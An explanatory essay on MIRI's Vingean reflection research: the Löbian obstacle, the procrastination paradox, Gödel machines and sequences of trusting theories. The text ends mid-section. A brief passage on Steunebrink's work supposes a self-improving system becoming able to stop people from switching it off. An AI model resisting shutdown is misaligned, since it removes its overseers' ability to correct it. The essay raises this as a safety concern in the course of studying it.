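# Fallenstein and Soares on Vingean reflection and the procrastination paradox

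## What problem were Fallenstein and Soares trying to solve?

Vingean reflection is reasoning about an agent smarter than the reasoner. It matters for artificial agents that can rewrite their own program or build a new one, because such an agent must decide whether to run a more capable version without being able to foresee what that version will do. Between 2013 and 2015, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, studied what sort of reasoning could justify running the new version. Here, a *successor* is any agent that an agent builds or turns itself into. This includes an unchanged copy, since an agent that leaves its code alone still relies on its later self.

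In *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, a research agenda for MIRI, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) consider it likely that people would write a generally intelligent program that then improves itself or builds something better, rather than write a superintelligent program directly. How the final system behaves would depend on how well the first one reasoned about the change. They write that engineers can use existing techniques to check that a "smart" military drone obeys its rules of engagement, but that checking an artificial general that runs an entire war is a different problem, because the general has far more freedom to come up with strategies nobody expected.

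### The Vingean principle

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its programmers had decided to run it without knowing which moves it would make. If they could have predicted every move, they could have beaten Kasparov themselves. But they knew how the program searched through possible continuations, and this gave them good reason to believe something more abstract, that it would look for winning moves and find good ones.

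Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, turned this observation into the rule that an agent must reason abstractly about a smarter successor, since it would have to be as smart as the successor to predict its every action. They called this the *Vingean principle*, after the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. When Vinge tried to write about an intelligence greater than a human's, the editor John Campbell turned the idea down in a letter, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else" (quoted in Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty*).

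Under this principle, a parent agent may still know its successor's source code and goals, and may be sure that the successor will never make an illegal move. It lacks only the full list of the successor's outputs. So its claims about the successor must take the form "whatever the successor does on seeing *o*, the result will be at least this good", without mentioning any particular action. In Fallenstein and Soares's stricter sense of the term, Vingean reflection is reliable reasoning of this kind.

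### Why expected utility maximisation does not fit

In a January 2015 technical report, *Vingean Reflection: Reliable Reasoning for Self-Improving Agents*, Fallenstein and Soares argued for studying Vingean reflection. In the abstract, which MIRI's *New report* reprints, they argue that theoretical work should use formal models that reflect the Vingean principle, and that the usual model of a rational agent does not.

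The usual model is expected utility maximisation. The agent goes through its possible actions, works out how probable each outcome would be under each action, weights the outcomes by how good they are, and takes the action with the highest average. Now suppose the agent takes one action *a*, after which its successor sees an observation *o* and takes a second action *b*. The value of the first action is

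V(a) = Σₒ P(o | a) · max_b U(a, o, b)

where P is probability and U is utility. The trouble lies in the "max". To compute it, the parent must find the best reply to every observation the successor might make, and finding those replies was supposed to be the successor's job. With ten possible observations and five replies the parent evaluates 50 cases for each first action. Over ten such rounds it evaluates about 10¹⁷. Cost is the lesser difficulty, though. A parent that had finished the calculation could write the answers into a table and would have no use for a smarter successor.

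This way of planning is called backwards induction. Soares and Fallenstein consider it naive for this purpose because if the parent can check what the successor would do in every scenario, the successor is not smarter than the parent in any way.

Standard probability theory doesn't let a parent that knows its successor's program assign probabilities to the successor's actions instead of working them out. The theory assumes that a reasoner already knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Soares and Fallenstein illustrate this with a complicated machine in a box that drops a ball into one of two chutes. A real reasoner could know exactly which machine is in the box and still be unsure where the ball will come out, whereas the standard theory allows uncertainty only about which machine it is. The theory likewise treats all the outputs of a successor with known source code as known.

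### Why they turned to formal proof

A proof can establish a general claim without checking every case. For example, one can prove that a sorting program puts every list in order without sorting any lists. That makes proof a workable model of abstract reasoning, and in the 2015 abstract Fallenstein and Soares call it the best one currently available. They add that real agents are unlikely to base their behaviour entirely on proofs.

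Soares and Fallenstein also note that people already use formal logical systems when they want extreme reliability, as in autopilot software, and that an agent about to make a dangerous change to itself might want to use them too. When Eliezer Yudkowsky announced the tiling paper in 2013, he argued that small risks accumulate over many rewrites. Suppose each rewrite independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of corrupting the agent's goals. After a thousand rewrites, the chance that at least one has done so is about 63%. Testing each new version on sample problems leaves a risk of this kind at every step. A chain of proofs avoids this accumulation if its axioms are true. Yudkowsky limited the claim to certain kinds of self-modification at certain stages of development, where the agent is reasoning about code running on a nearly deterministic chip.

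### The logic the argument needs

A *formal theory* T consists of axioms and rules of inference precise enough for a computer to check any supposed proof. Peano arithmetic (PA) is a theory of the whole numbers. ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, is strong enough for nearly all of mathematics. Logicians write T ⊢ φ for "T proves the statement φ", as in PA ⊢ 2 + 2 = 4.

Proofs are strings of symbols, and numbers can encode strings, so a theory T with enough arithmetic can express statements about proofs, including its own. The notation □φ stands for the sentence "there is a proof of φ in T". For example, PA proves □(2 + 2 = 4), because checking a given proof is a finite calculation.

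A theory is *consistent* if it proves no contradiction, such as 0 = 1, and *sound* if everything it proves is true. Soundness is the stronger property. For example, adding the false axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a theory that is consistent but unsound.

That example depends on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: a consistent theory with a computable list of axioms and enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. PA cannot prove that 0 = 1 is unprovable in PA, although ZFC can.

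Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb published in 1955, extends the limit from contradictions to every statement. A *reflection principle* has the form □φ → φ, "if φ is provable in T, then φ". Löb showed that T can prove this principle only if T also proves φ, even though the principle seems harmless to anyone who trusts T. For example, PA can prove "if PA proves that every even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, then every such number is" only if PA can prove the statement about even numbers itself. When φ is 0 = 1, the reflection principle is equivalent to "T is consistent", so Löb's theorem implies Gödel's result.

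The proof is short if one takes Gödel's theorem as given:

1. Suppose T proves □φ → φ. Add the axiom "not φ" to T.
2. The enlarged theory proves "not □φ", that is, "T has no proof of φ".
3. T has a proof of φ exactly when the enlarged theory is inconsistent. So the enlarged theory has just proved its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem it must therefore be inconsistent, which means that T proves φ.

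Suppose an agent that acts only on proofs in T wants to approve a successor that does the same. The natural argument is that the successor will act only on what it has proved in T, that what T proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be good. The second step is the reflection principle for T. If T contained that principle for every φ, T would prove every φ, including 0 = 1. If T is consistent, the agent can use the principle only for statements T already proves, which doesn't help with conclusions the successor has yet to reach. An agent that acts on proofs in a theory therefore cannot prove that a successor using the same theory can be trusted. This problem is called the *Löbian obstacle*.

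### What the 2013 tiling paper did and left open

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had run into this Löbian obstacle first, when they tried to model a *tiling agent* in the most straightforward way. A tiling agent's decision rule approves building successors with the same kind of decision rule and the same goal, so the pattern repeats from one generation to the next like tiles on a floor. They found technical ways around the obstacle, but said that these only partly addressed the underlying puzzle. They also extended the model to deterministic environments that the agent knows only in part, and sketched what they called a very crude extension to probabilities and expected utility. Mihaly Barasz and Paul Christiano helped refine the work substantially at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, and a second workshop followed in April 2013.

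Fallenstein and Soares left two larger problems unsolved. The first is that a parent agent cannot extend its trust in a successor's proofs to the successor's probable conclusions. New facts cannot invalidate a proof, but they can make a claim that looks 95% likely today look 10% likely tomorrow. The second concerns agents with limited computing power, which cannot search all options for the best one, but for which accepting any option above a threshold is too weak a standard. Jürgen Schmidhuber had proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite is an improvement, but Yudkowsky thought Schmidhuber's criterion for replacing one program with another was underspecified. Demski's *Understanding Trust* later sketched basic tiling results for agents that maximise expected utility.

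Readers of the announcement questioned whether the model was worth studying. One compared it to modelling a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that adjusts its own weights. The commenter argued that there might be 10¹⁰ equally plausible models of AI, so work on any single one would probably prove irrelevant. Yudkowsky replied that research on a hard question has to start somewhere, and that once a formal model exists, people can state exactly what it fails to do. The announcement already contained an analogy in defence of the approach. A method for playing perfect chess with infinite computing power is a long way from Deep Blue, but someone who cannot describe even that method is confused about chess. The analogy is a fair defence of starting with an idealised problem, but it does not show which idealisation to pick, because everyone agrees on the rules of chess,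 whereas nobody knew what a self-improving AI would look like.

### What the follow-up work added

Fallenstein and Soares began by adopting the setting of Orseau and Ring's *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012), in which the agent is part of the environment, which computes it and can modify it. In the standard picture, which Orseau and Ring criticised, the agent sits outside its environment and exchanges actions and observations with it. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised agent, works this way, so nothing in the world can alter its code or use up its memory. Orseau and Ring instead model the agent as a sequence of policies π₁, π₂, …, each a complete description of the agent at one moment. A function ρ gives the probability of the next policy given all the earlier ones, and a utility function scores the sequence. The designer chooses only π₁, subject to a limit on its length. One example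 is an agent made of a pattern of cells in Conway's Game of Life, a grid on which simple rules update each cell. The agent scores a point for every step on which its "heart" survives, and stray patterns drifting in from outside can destroy it.

In *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (2014), Fallenstein and Soares pointed out that a self-improving agent choosing its next version is in the same position as this designer. AIXI assumes that its future versions will maximise expected utility. An embedded agent has to convince itself that its future versions will behave well, and it can use the same tools whether the next version is a radical redesign or an exact copy. Fallenstein and Soares reduced the model to one observation and one action, where the action includes the state in which the agent leaves itself, so keeping the old code is just one of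 the possible self-modifications.

They also replaced the 2013 model's yes-or-no goal with expected utility, so that one successor could be better than another without either failing. Unlike in the framework they had rejected, their agent never has to calculate the expected utility of any particular action. It has only a definition of expected utility, and it looks for a proof, which can be abstract, that one option is at least as good as another.

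They described a second failure in this model, in addition to the Löbian obstacle. In the *procrastination paradox*, an agent that fully trusts its successors concludes that one of them will do the task. Each successor concludes the same, so the task is never done. A good theory of trust between agents therefore had to avoid both too little trust and too much. Some of the follow-up work explored constructions that might do this: infinite sequences of theories in which each justifies trust in the next, and Fallenstein's model polymorphism, which preserves trust through any finite number of updates.

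Several people share the credit for these results. The main works are:

- December 2013: notes from a MIRI workshop. Fallenstein wrote up an infinite sequence of sound theories, each of which proves the next consistent. Yudkowsky wrote up the procrastination paradox.
- 2014: *Problems of self-reference*, by Fallenstein and Soares, for that year's conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI 2014). It cites a separate paper by Fallenstein, also from 2014, on procrastination in probabilistic logic.
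- January 2015: *Vingean Reflection*, the report by Fallenstein and Soares that reviews the work on proof-based agents. It was the fourth of six reports in which MIRI explained its research agenda.
- August 2015: *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL*, by Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, for a conference on interactive theorem proving in Nanjing. It was among the papers for which a grant-maker later collected expert opinions, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016).

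Higher-order logic (HOL) is the basis of several computer programs that check proofs. As MIRI's *New paper* explains, Kumar had shown that HOL contains a model of itself if it contains a model of set theory, and Fallenstein and Kumar showed that a simpler axiom is enough to supply the model of set theory. They next planned to use such a proof checker to build toy agents that reason by model polymorphism.

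## Why does an agent either distrust its successor or put off its task forever?

In Fallenstein and Soares's 2014 model, both failures come from one step in a short proof, where the agent treats whatever its successor proves as true. The agent cannot approve its successor without this step, but if it can always take the step, it can justify never doing its task.

### An agent that checks proofs

The agent makes one observation *o* and then takes one action *a*, each from a finite list. EU(o, a), a number between 0 and 1, is the expected utility of taking *a* after seeing *o*. The agent has three parts:

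- The *fallback policy* is an ordinary program that picks a default action f(o) for every observation.
- The *suggester* is a cleverer program that the designers do not fully trust. It returns either an error or an action *a* with a supposed proof, in a fixed theory T such as ZFC, of the *target theorem* EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, f(o)).
- The *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action *a*. Otherwise it takes f(o).

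This is a *suggester-verifier agent*. If the fallback action is worth 0.6, the verifier may accept an action worth 0.6 or more, but it will never accept one worth less, as long as everything T proves is true. The verifier can be much simpler than the suggester, because checking a proof is easier than finding one.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had proposed aiming for a system that is "probably beneficial and almost certainly not destructive". Fallenstein and Soares use a different component for each half of this aim. The fallback is to do nothing, which is unlikely to destroy the world, and the suggester is meant to find something better.

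The designers can defend running this agent with the following argument. The agent either takes the fallback action or takes one it has proved in T to be at least as good. If T proves only true statements, the agent does at least as well as its fallback policy. The question is whether the agent can use the same argument to defend building a successor of the same design.

### How the agent would approve a successor

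Suppose action *a* installs a successor with its own fallback policy f′, its own suggester and a theory T′. The successor will see an observation o′, with probability P′(o′), and take an action π′(o′). EU′ gives the expected utility of actions at that later moment. With probability P′(∗), the successor instead stops working as an agent, for example because someone takes its computer apart, and the expected utility is then EU′∗.

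The proof needs three assumptions:

- **Effect of the action.** T proves that EU(o, a) = P′(∗)·EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′)·EU′(o′, π′(o′)), where the sum runs over all observations o′. In words, taking *a* really does hand control to this successor.
- **New fallback.** T proves that P′(∗)·EU′∗ + Σ P′(o′)·EU′(o′, f′(o′)) ≥ EU(o, f(o)). If the successor only ever used its fallback policy, the result would be no worse than the parent's own fallback action.
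- **Trust.** For every property φ, T proves that for all numbers n, if T′ proves φ(n), then φ(n) is true. Numbers can encode observations and actions, so this covers claims about both.

The agent can now reason as follows, entirely within T:

1. The successor's code guarantees that π′(o′) either equals f′(o′) or comes with a proof in T′ that EU′(o′, π′(o′)) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)).
2. If the two actions are equal, the inequality holds trivially. If the successor has a proof, the inequality holds by the trust assumption.
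3. So the successor does at least as well as its fallback policy on every observation, and therefore on average.
4. By the assumption about the action's effect, the successor's average is EU(o, a). By the assumption about the new fallback, this is at least EU(o, f(o)), which is the target theorem.

For example, suppose there are two equally likely observations, no chance of a breakdown, and a new fallback policy worth 0.4 on one observation and 0.8 on the other. The parent knows that the successor will get at least these amounts, so at least 0.6 on average. If the parent's own fallback action is worth 0.6, it can approve the rewrite without working out what the successor will do in either case. The Vingean principle calls for this kind of abstract reasoning.

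### Keeping the same theory

The first two assumptions are about the environment, and a parent can often expect to meet them. The trust assumption is purely about logic. Ideally, it would hold with T′ = T, so that an agent could, for example, improve its suggester and keep using the same theory.

The diagonal lemma lets a theory's axioms refer to the theory itself, so one can extend ZFC with axioms stating that the extended theory is trustworthy. But the extended theory then proves its own consistency (take φ(n) to be 0 = 1), so by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent.

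The approval proof applies the trust assumption to the claim that an action a′ is at least as good as the new fallback action, EU′(o′, a′) ≥ EU′(o′, f′(o′)). If T makes this assumption about its own proofs, Löb's theorem implies that T proves the claim for every observation and every action. As Fallenstein and Soares point out, T then proves that the new fallback policy is the worst of all possible policies. Every action has a valid proof of its target theorem, so the successor's verifier no longer rules out any action.

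If both agents instead use plain ZFC, which mathematicians generally believe to be consistent, step 2 fails because ZFC cannot prove the trust assumption about itself. This failure, called the Löbian obstacle, blocks the argument even for rewrites that look obviously safe to a person.

Although this argument fails, others can still work. If a successor is simple enough, the parent can use ZFC to trace its calculation to the end and check the resulting action directly. But this requires predicting the successor's behaviour, so the method doesn't work for a successor smarter than the parent.

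### The button that nobody presses

It might seem that the agent could do with a bit more faith in itself. Fallenstein and Soares use a small example to show where that leads. An agent's only goal is that someone presses a certain button, and it does not matter when. At each moment the agent can press (action 1) or wait (action 0). If it waits, it finds itself in exactly the same situation at the next moment, with the same code. There is only one possible observation, so I leave it out of the notation:

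- EU(1) = 1.
- EU(0) = EU(whatever the same agent does next).
- The fallback action is 1, to press.

To wait, the agent needs a proof that EU(0) ≥ EU(1). If T trusts itself, there is one:

1. At the next moment, the agent will either press or wait.
2. If it presses, the goal is achieved, so waiting now is worth 1.
3. If it waits, its verifier must have accepted a proof in T that EU(0) ≥ EU(1). By the trust assumption that inequality is true, so waiting now is again worth at least 1.
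4. Either way, EU(0) ≥ EU(1).

Once the suggester supplies this proof, the agent waits. Nothing has changed at the next moment, so the suggester supplies the same proof and the agent waits again. The agent never presses the button, so waiting was actually worth 0. This is the procrastination paradox. The equation for EU(0) does not rule out the mistake, because for an agent that always waits it becomes EU(0) = EU(0), which any value satisfies.

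Step 3 is unavailable if the agent uses ZFC instead of T. If ZFC is consistent, no suggester could get a ZFC agent to wait in this example. Suppose a suggester supplied a valid proof that EU(0) ≥ EU(1). By tracing the agent's program, one could then prove in ZFC that the agent waits and that all its identical later versions wait too. ZFC would therefore prove both EU(0) = 0 and EU(0) ≥ 1, a contradiction. So the agent defaults to pressing the button.

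Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as the way ZFC solves the procrastination paradox. But the solution depends on a good fallback policy. The ZFC agent presses the button because its designers made pressing the default, and its distrust of its successor would also stop it from making a rewrite it needed.

### A different theory for each successor

Löb's theorem applies to a theory that trusts itself. Giving each agent a different theory, so that T₀ trusts T₁, T₁ trusts T₂, and so on without end, gets around the theorem but also fails if the trust is complete. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and the Oxford researcher Stuart Armstrong proved that if each theory in such a sequence contains ordinary arithmetic and proves that everything the next one proves is true, then every theory in the sequence proves something false about the ordinary whole numbers.

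To turn the button story into a proof, suppose agent *n* uses theory Tₙ and presses the button unless Tₙ proves that some later agent presses it.

1. Tₙ can prove that agent n+1 either presses the button or has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that some agent after n+1 presses it.
2. Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, so if there is such a proof, some agent after n+1 does press it.
3. Either way, Tₙ has proved that some agent after *n* presses the button.
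4. By its rule, agent *n* therefore doesn't press it. The same goes for every other agent, so nobody presses it.
5. Each theory has therefore proved a false statement.

The proof assumes that arithmetic can define the sequence of theories, since otherwise the rule could not be written as a formula. Any sequence an AI could compute meets this condition.

The theories can still be consistent. The 2013 tiling paper contained such a sequence, and Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, observes that its theories are consistent but unsound. In the button story, T₀ proves that some agent presses, but it can also prove of each particular agent that it does not. No finite proof can go through all the agents, so the two claims need not produce a contradiction. Such a theory is true only of "nonstandard" numbers, which include extra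 elements larger than all the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. The theory places the button press at a time numbered by one of these extra elements, which never arrives.

An agent could put off its task forever even if its theory never produces a contradiction, so consistency is too weak a test for the theory.

### Is infinity to blame?

In an online discussion of the paradox, one commenter argued that the agent's reasoning was invalid because each agent passes responsibility to the next, like an induction with no base case. This can happen only if the chain of successors has no end. If the universe is finite, or if the first agent builds in a countdown that each successor must lower, some agent eventually presses the button. Another commenter doubted that this could happen in real life and found it unreasonable to demand correct answers to infinite decision problems, since so many methods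 of reasoning fail on them.

The reply to the first point was that the problem does come from agents leaving the task to their successors forever, but that ruling this out limits how many generations of successors an agent can trust. Researchers wanted an agent that could trust an unlimited line of them. An agent with a countdown of 100 eventually presses the button, but it can approve at most 100 generations of successors. Someone would have to choose that number in advance, without knowing how many rewrites the agent will need.

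The answer to the second point was that a person sees at once that they have to press the button now, even if time is infinite. A formal model that does not produce this conclusion lacks some part of good reasoning, and until someone identifies that part, it is hard to be confident in the model in other situations.

I find the reply about the countdown more convincing than the appeal to what people find obvious, because that appeal doesn't show that an actual machine would ever face the problem. But an agent with a finite life can still procrastinate if its model of the future has no last moment, since the argument for waiting then holds at every moment the agent exists. It is a separate question whether the agent could keep an open-ended future and weaken its trust in its successor, or give less weight to distant events.

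### Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Both obstacles matter for the best-known design for a self-improving program, which Schmidhuber describes in *Gödel Machines*. A computer runs an ordinary problem solver alongside a proof searcher. The searcher looks for a program that rewrites the machine's code and a proof that running that program now gives higher utility than leaving the code unchanged. When it finds both, the machine runs the program, which may replace any of the machine's software, including the proof searcher.

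The comparison is stricter than it looks. Leaving the code as it is means continuing the search, so its value includes every better rewrite that the machine might find later. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine carries out is globally optimal, assuming that its axioms are consistent. (The argument really needs them to be sound, since a consistent theory with a false axiom could prove a false comparison.)

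Fallenstein and Soares model a Gödel machine as a suggester-verifier agent whose fallback policy is to remain a Gödel machine. They give two reasons why it has trouble approving rewrites of its own code.

One problem arises if the machine wants to turn itself into another Gödel machine with the same theory. It has to show that the new machine will act well, but it can't prove that the theory is consistent. It could restrict itself to successors with weaker theories, but Fallenstein and Soares consider this restriction undesirable.

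The other difficulty concerns the old program. If the machine rejects a rewrite, it remains a Gödel machine whose theory it can't prove consistent. If that theory were inconsistent, the searcher could find a "proof" in favour of any policy, and the policy it found might happen to be the best one. To prove that a rewrite is strictly better than staying the same, the machine would have to rule this out, and it can't. A suggester-verifier agent that falls back on doing nothing avoids this difficulty because its fallback policy doesn't rely on proofs.

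Schmidhuber also offers a relaxed version, in which a rewrite only has to be at least as good as leaving the code alone. This helps little, because if the unchanged machine might happen to find the best policy, only a provably optimal rewrite is sure to match it. A rewrite that pulls a lever giving the maximum reward forever would qualify, but most improvements would not.

A better defence is that the machine may not need to trust its theory to compare two programs. Schmidhuber suggests that it may be easy to prove that doubling the speed of part of the proof searcher is worth the short time the change takes. In another online discussion, readers considered a general version of this idea, in which the machine proves only that the new searcher accepts the same theorems as the old one. The objection was that this justifies copying the theorem prover but not the rule of acting on what it proves.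 I think the objection is right, because if the theory is unsound, a faster searcher may reach a harmful rewrite sooner. Proving the same theorems faster therefore does not guarantee that the new searcher is at least as good as the old one.

The optimality theorem is consistent with all of this, because it applies only to the rewrites that a Gödel machine makes and does not promise that it will make any. Schmidhuber accepts that the machine must ignore improvements it cannot prove useful, and that one can construct pathological cases in which it never proves a target theorem. He argues that these restrictions "should not worry us", because without a proof humans could not do much either. The criticism matters because the restriction may also apply to ordinary improvements. Humans do accept rewrites without such proofs, since they are willing to assume that ZFC is sound.

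### Responses from Schmidhuber's group

Schmidhuber's colleague Bas Steunebrink knew of the problem before the 2014 paper. In *Bas Steunebrink on Self-Reflective Programming*, an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), he said he was building a Gödel machine in consultation with MIRI. He considered the engineering side of self-inspection solved, because his system Sleight gave a running program about 50 million opportunities per second to inspect itself. But he listed Löb's theorem among the possible theoretical hurdles. He was also not optimistic that anyone could program an "ultimate algorithm", run it and sit back, and thought people might have to raise AI systems more like children.

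Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber (2016), in *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers*, take up this second idea. They cite the 2014 paper and complain that researchers studying self-improvement usually ask only whether an agent can prove that a modification is good, and neglect where the modification comes from. They propose "experience-based AI" as an alternative to "distracting us with proof-theoretical issues". They also doubt that proof-based systems are safe, because such a system might perfectly optimise a utility function that was flawed from the start.

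That is a serious worry, but it would remain even if someone removed the Löbian obstacle, and it refutes neither argument about the Gödel machine. The proposal avoids both arguments by giving up proofs. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017), self-modifications are small, additive, tentative, rated over time and reversible, and the evidence for them is how they have worked so far. This can correct a bad change only while someone or something is still able to reverse it. For a related reason, Steunebrink requires the system's ethical constraints to become stable before it is capable of stopping people from switching it off.

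Later developers have dropped proofs for practical reasons too. The Decoder describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a self-modifying system from the Saudi university KAUST. It chooses which versions of itself to develop further by estimating how well all of a version's descendants will perform. The team found this necessary because an agent with a high test score may produce weak descendants.

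## How can an agent trust its successors without either failure?

An agent needs some trust in its successor's proofs, but complete trust lets it procrastinate. Fallenstein and others therefore tried to limit this trust to a fixed number of generations, to certain kinds of statement, or to a certain number of future steps. Each limit rules out some goals or requires stronger mathematical assumptions.

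### A finite ladder of theories

The simplest construction comes from the 2013 tiling paper. Let T₀ be ZFC, and let each Tₙ₊₁ be Tₙ plus axioms stating that whatever Tₙ proves is true. None of these theories has such axioms about itself, so Löb's theorem does not make them inconsistent. Fallenstein and Soares note that every Tₙ is consistent if there is a *strongly inaccessible cardinal*, an infinite size so large that its existence gives ZFC a model. ZFC cannot prove that such a cardinal exists.

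An agent with T₇ can use the approval proof to build a successor with T₆. After seven rewrites, the agent has only ZFC and can't justify another rewrite this way. In the button example, the agents can wait at most seven times, because the agent with ZFC presses the button by default.

Leaving the code unchanged also uses up a theory, so an agent that acts once a second reaches the bottom of the ladder in seven seconds. A taller ladder is easy to specify, since a short program can generate the axioms of Tₙ for any n. One reviewer in Open Philanthropy's collection considered this an easier solution than the ones MIRI usually pursued, but accepted that MIRI had reason to find it unsatisfying. The ladder has the same drawback as a countdown, and every successor also has a weaker theory than its parent.

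### A sequence with no last theory

Christiano and Fallenstein found a sequence that never runs out. Fallenstein defines it as follows:

Tₙ = PA + "if n does not encode a ZFC proof of a contradiction, then Tₙ₊₁ is consistent"

The numbers now go up, so an agent with Tₙ builds a successor with Tₙ₊₁ and can continue indefinitely.

Stiennon, in *Recursively-defined logical theories are well-defined*, presents a proof by Will Sawin and Fallenstein that definitions of this kind pick out exactly one sequence of theories, even though T₀ refers to T₁, T₁ refers to T₂, and there is no last theory to start from. The same result shows why the condition about ZFC matters. Suppose each theory simply trusted everything the next one proves. A sequence of inconsistent theories would fit this definition, since a theory that trusts an inconsistent theory is itself inconsistent. Only one sequence can fit, so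 all the theories would be inconsistent.

With the condition in place, each theory still proves that the next is consistent. For example, PA can prove by calculation that the number 5 does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC, and the extra axiom of T₅ then implies that T₆ is consistent. But PA cannot prove this for all numbers at once, because that would amount to proving that ZFC is consistent.

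If ZFC is consistent, every Tₙ is sound:

1. Suppose, while reasoning inside ZFC, that ZFC is inconsistent. Let n be the smallest number that encodes a proof of a contradiction. The condition fails at n, so the extra axiom of Tₙ adds nothing and Tₙ is equivalent to PA.
2. Then Tₙ₋₁ is PA plus "PA is consistent", Tₙ₋₂ adds the consistency of that theory, and so on up to T₀. ZFC proves that all of these are consistent.
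3. ZFC has therefore proved that if T₀ is inconsistent, then ZFC is consistent.
4. If T₀ really were inconsistent, ZFC could check the contradiction and conclude that ZFC is consistent. By Gödel's theorem ZFC would then be inconsistent. So T₀ is consistent.
5. If Tₙ₊₁ were inconsistent, Tₙ would prove both that it is and that it isn't. So consistency passes from T₀ to every later theory.
6. The only axiom that Tₙ adds to PA is therefore true.

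Each theory is weaker than the one before, but Fallenstein argues that the loss is mild. Logicians measure the strength of a theory by an infinite number called its proof-theoretic ordinal. Ordinals can't keep decreasing forever, so from some point on all the theories have the same ordinal.

### Which goals this covers

If an agent knows that the next theory is consistent, it can trust that theory's proofs of *Π1 statements*, which have the form "every number has this checkable property". If such a statement is false, some number is a counterexample, and PA can verify it. A theory that proved the false statement would therefore also prove its negation and be inconsistent.

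Fallenstein's example is the goal of not destroying the world. If the world is computable, a finite calculation can determine whether anyone destroys it before time t. So the goal can be written as a Π1 statement, that for every t, nobody destroys the world before t. An agent using Tₙ can trust its successor's proofs about this goal, and the successor can trust the next agent's.

"Someone presses the button eventually" has a different form, which logicians call Σ1. One press would confirm it, but no finite wait can refute it. A consistent theory can prove a false Σ1 statement, as PA plus "PA is inconsistent" does. Fallenstein's theories never do this, but Tₙ can't prove that Tₙ₊₁ never does. So the agent can't wait merely because its successor will have proved that someone will press. This avoids the procrastination paradox, but the agent also can't use the argument to delegate a task with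 no deadline.

Fallenstein and Soares recover some of these goals by *discounting*, which gives later steps less weight. The agent now has to prove that the weighted sum of utilities for action *a* is at least the sum for its fallback action. Both sums are infinite, but the comparison is equivalent to the following claim for all numbers m and k:

(sum for *a* up to step m) + (all the weight after step m) ≥ (sum for the fallback up to step k)

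The left side of the inequality is calculated as if everything goes perfectly after step m. If *a* is worse, the inequality fails for some m and k. When the utilities, the weights and their total are computable rational numbers, a finite calculation can check the inequality for each m and k, so the comparison is a Π1 statement.

For example, let the weights be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, and let the agent get utility 1 on every step by which someone has pressed the button. Pressing at once gives a total weighted utility of 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. A plan never to press gets nothing in the first two steps and could get at most 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 1/4 after that. Pressing at once gets 1/2 on the first step, so two steps are enough to refute the claim that never pressing is at least as good. Waiting one step and then pressing gives only 1/2, so the original argument for waiting fails too. But this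 scheme changes the goal, because the agent now cares when someone presses the button.

### What proof theory allows

Logicians had studied such sequences long before MIRI did. Gaifman asked whether a program could list a sequence of consistent theories, each proving the next consistent. Harvey Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay independently showed that it could. *Descending sequences in reflection hierarchies* (Łełyk and Walsh, 2025) states the result with theories that are sound extensions of PA, as Fallenstein's are.

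In 1988, Visser went further and gave a sequence of consistent theories in which each fully trusts the next. These theories prove false Σ1 statements, as the theories in the button story do. Łełyk and Walsh reprove Visser's theorem using a condition much like Fallenstein's, in which theory n trusts the next one only if no number up to n encodes a contradiction in ZF (ZFC without the axiom of choice). Logicians thus knew of both kinds of sequence decades before 2013, and the newer part of MIRI's work was applying them to agents.

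There is a sharp boundary between these two degrees of trust. In *Reflection ranks and ordinal analysis*, Pakhomov and Walsh (2018) constructed a computable sequence of theories that prove no false Σ1 statements, where each theory proves that the next one proves no false Σ1 statements. (They call such theories 1-consistent or Π2-sound; *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) states the theorem directly in terms of Σ1 statements.) They also proved that no computable sequence can do the same for Σ2 statements, which have the form "there is a number x such that something checkable holds for every number y".

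If every agent has to decide within a time limit, "someone presses eventually" is a Σ1 statement, because a finite calculation determines what happens at each moment. The impossibility theorem therefore doesn't apply. An agent using one of Pakhomov and Walsh's theories could wait because it had proved that a later agent would press. It would be right, because its theory proves no false Σ1 statements. Eventually some agent would fail to find such a proof in time and would press by default.

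This doesn't contradict the 2013 theorem about the button. There, an agent presses only if its theory contains no proof that a later agent will press. Confirming that no proof exists takes an endless search, so "someone presses" becomes a Σ2 statement. The 2013 argument needs trust only in statements of this form, and the barrier that Pakhomov and Walsh found applies to it too.

Their positive result also has a drawback, because the axiom they add to form theory n is false. It states that some number p encodes a proof of a false Σ1 statement in a particular system of arithmetic, and that a ladder of trust with p − n steps exists. No ordinary number encodes such a proof, so p can only be a nonstandard number, and counting down from it never reaches zero in an ordinary number of steps. The construction is in effect the finite ladder again, but with a nonstandard number of steps. The false axioms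 have no false Σ1 consequences, but they can have more complicated false consequences, and the theorem sets no limit on how long the agents may wait.

Łełyk and Walsh asked whether sequences that no program can list do better. They found that it depends on how one encodes the sequence. With some encodings, trust can extend to Σ2 statements and beyond. This result is of little use to an AI, because the AI would have to compute which theory to give its successor.

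### Keeping the same theory

Fallenstein's other technique lets every generation use the same theory. The early version, *parametric polymorphism*, adds a symbol κ for an unspecified whole number and this axiom for every property φ:

if κ > 0, then for all n: □φ(n, κ) → φ(n, κ − 1)

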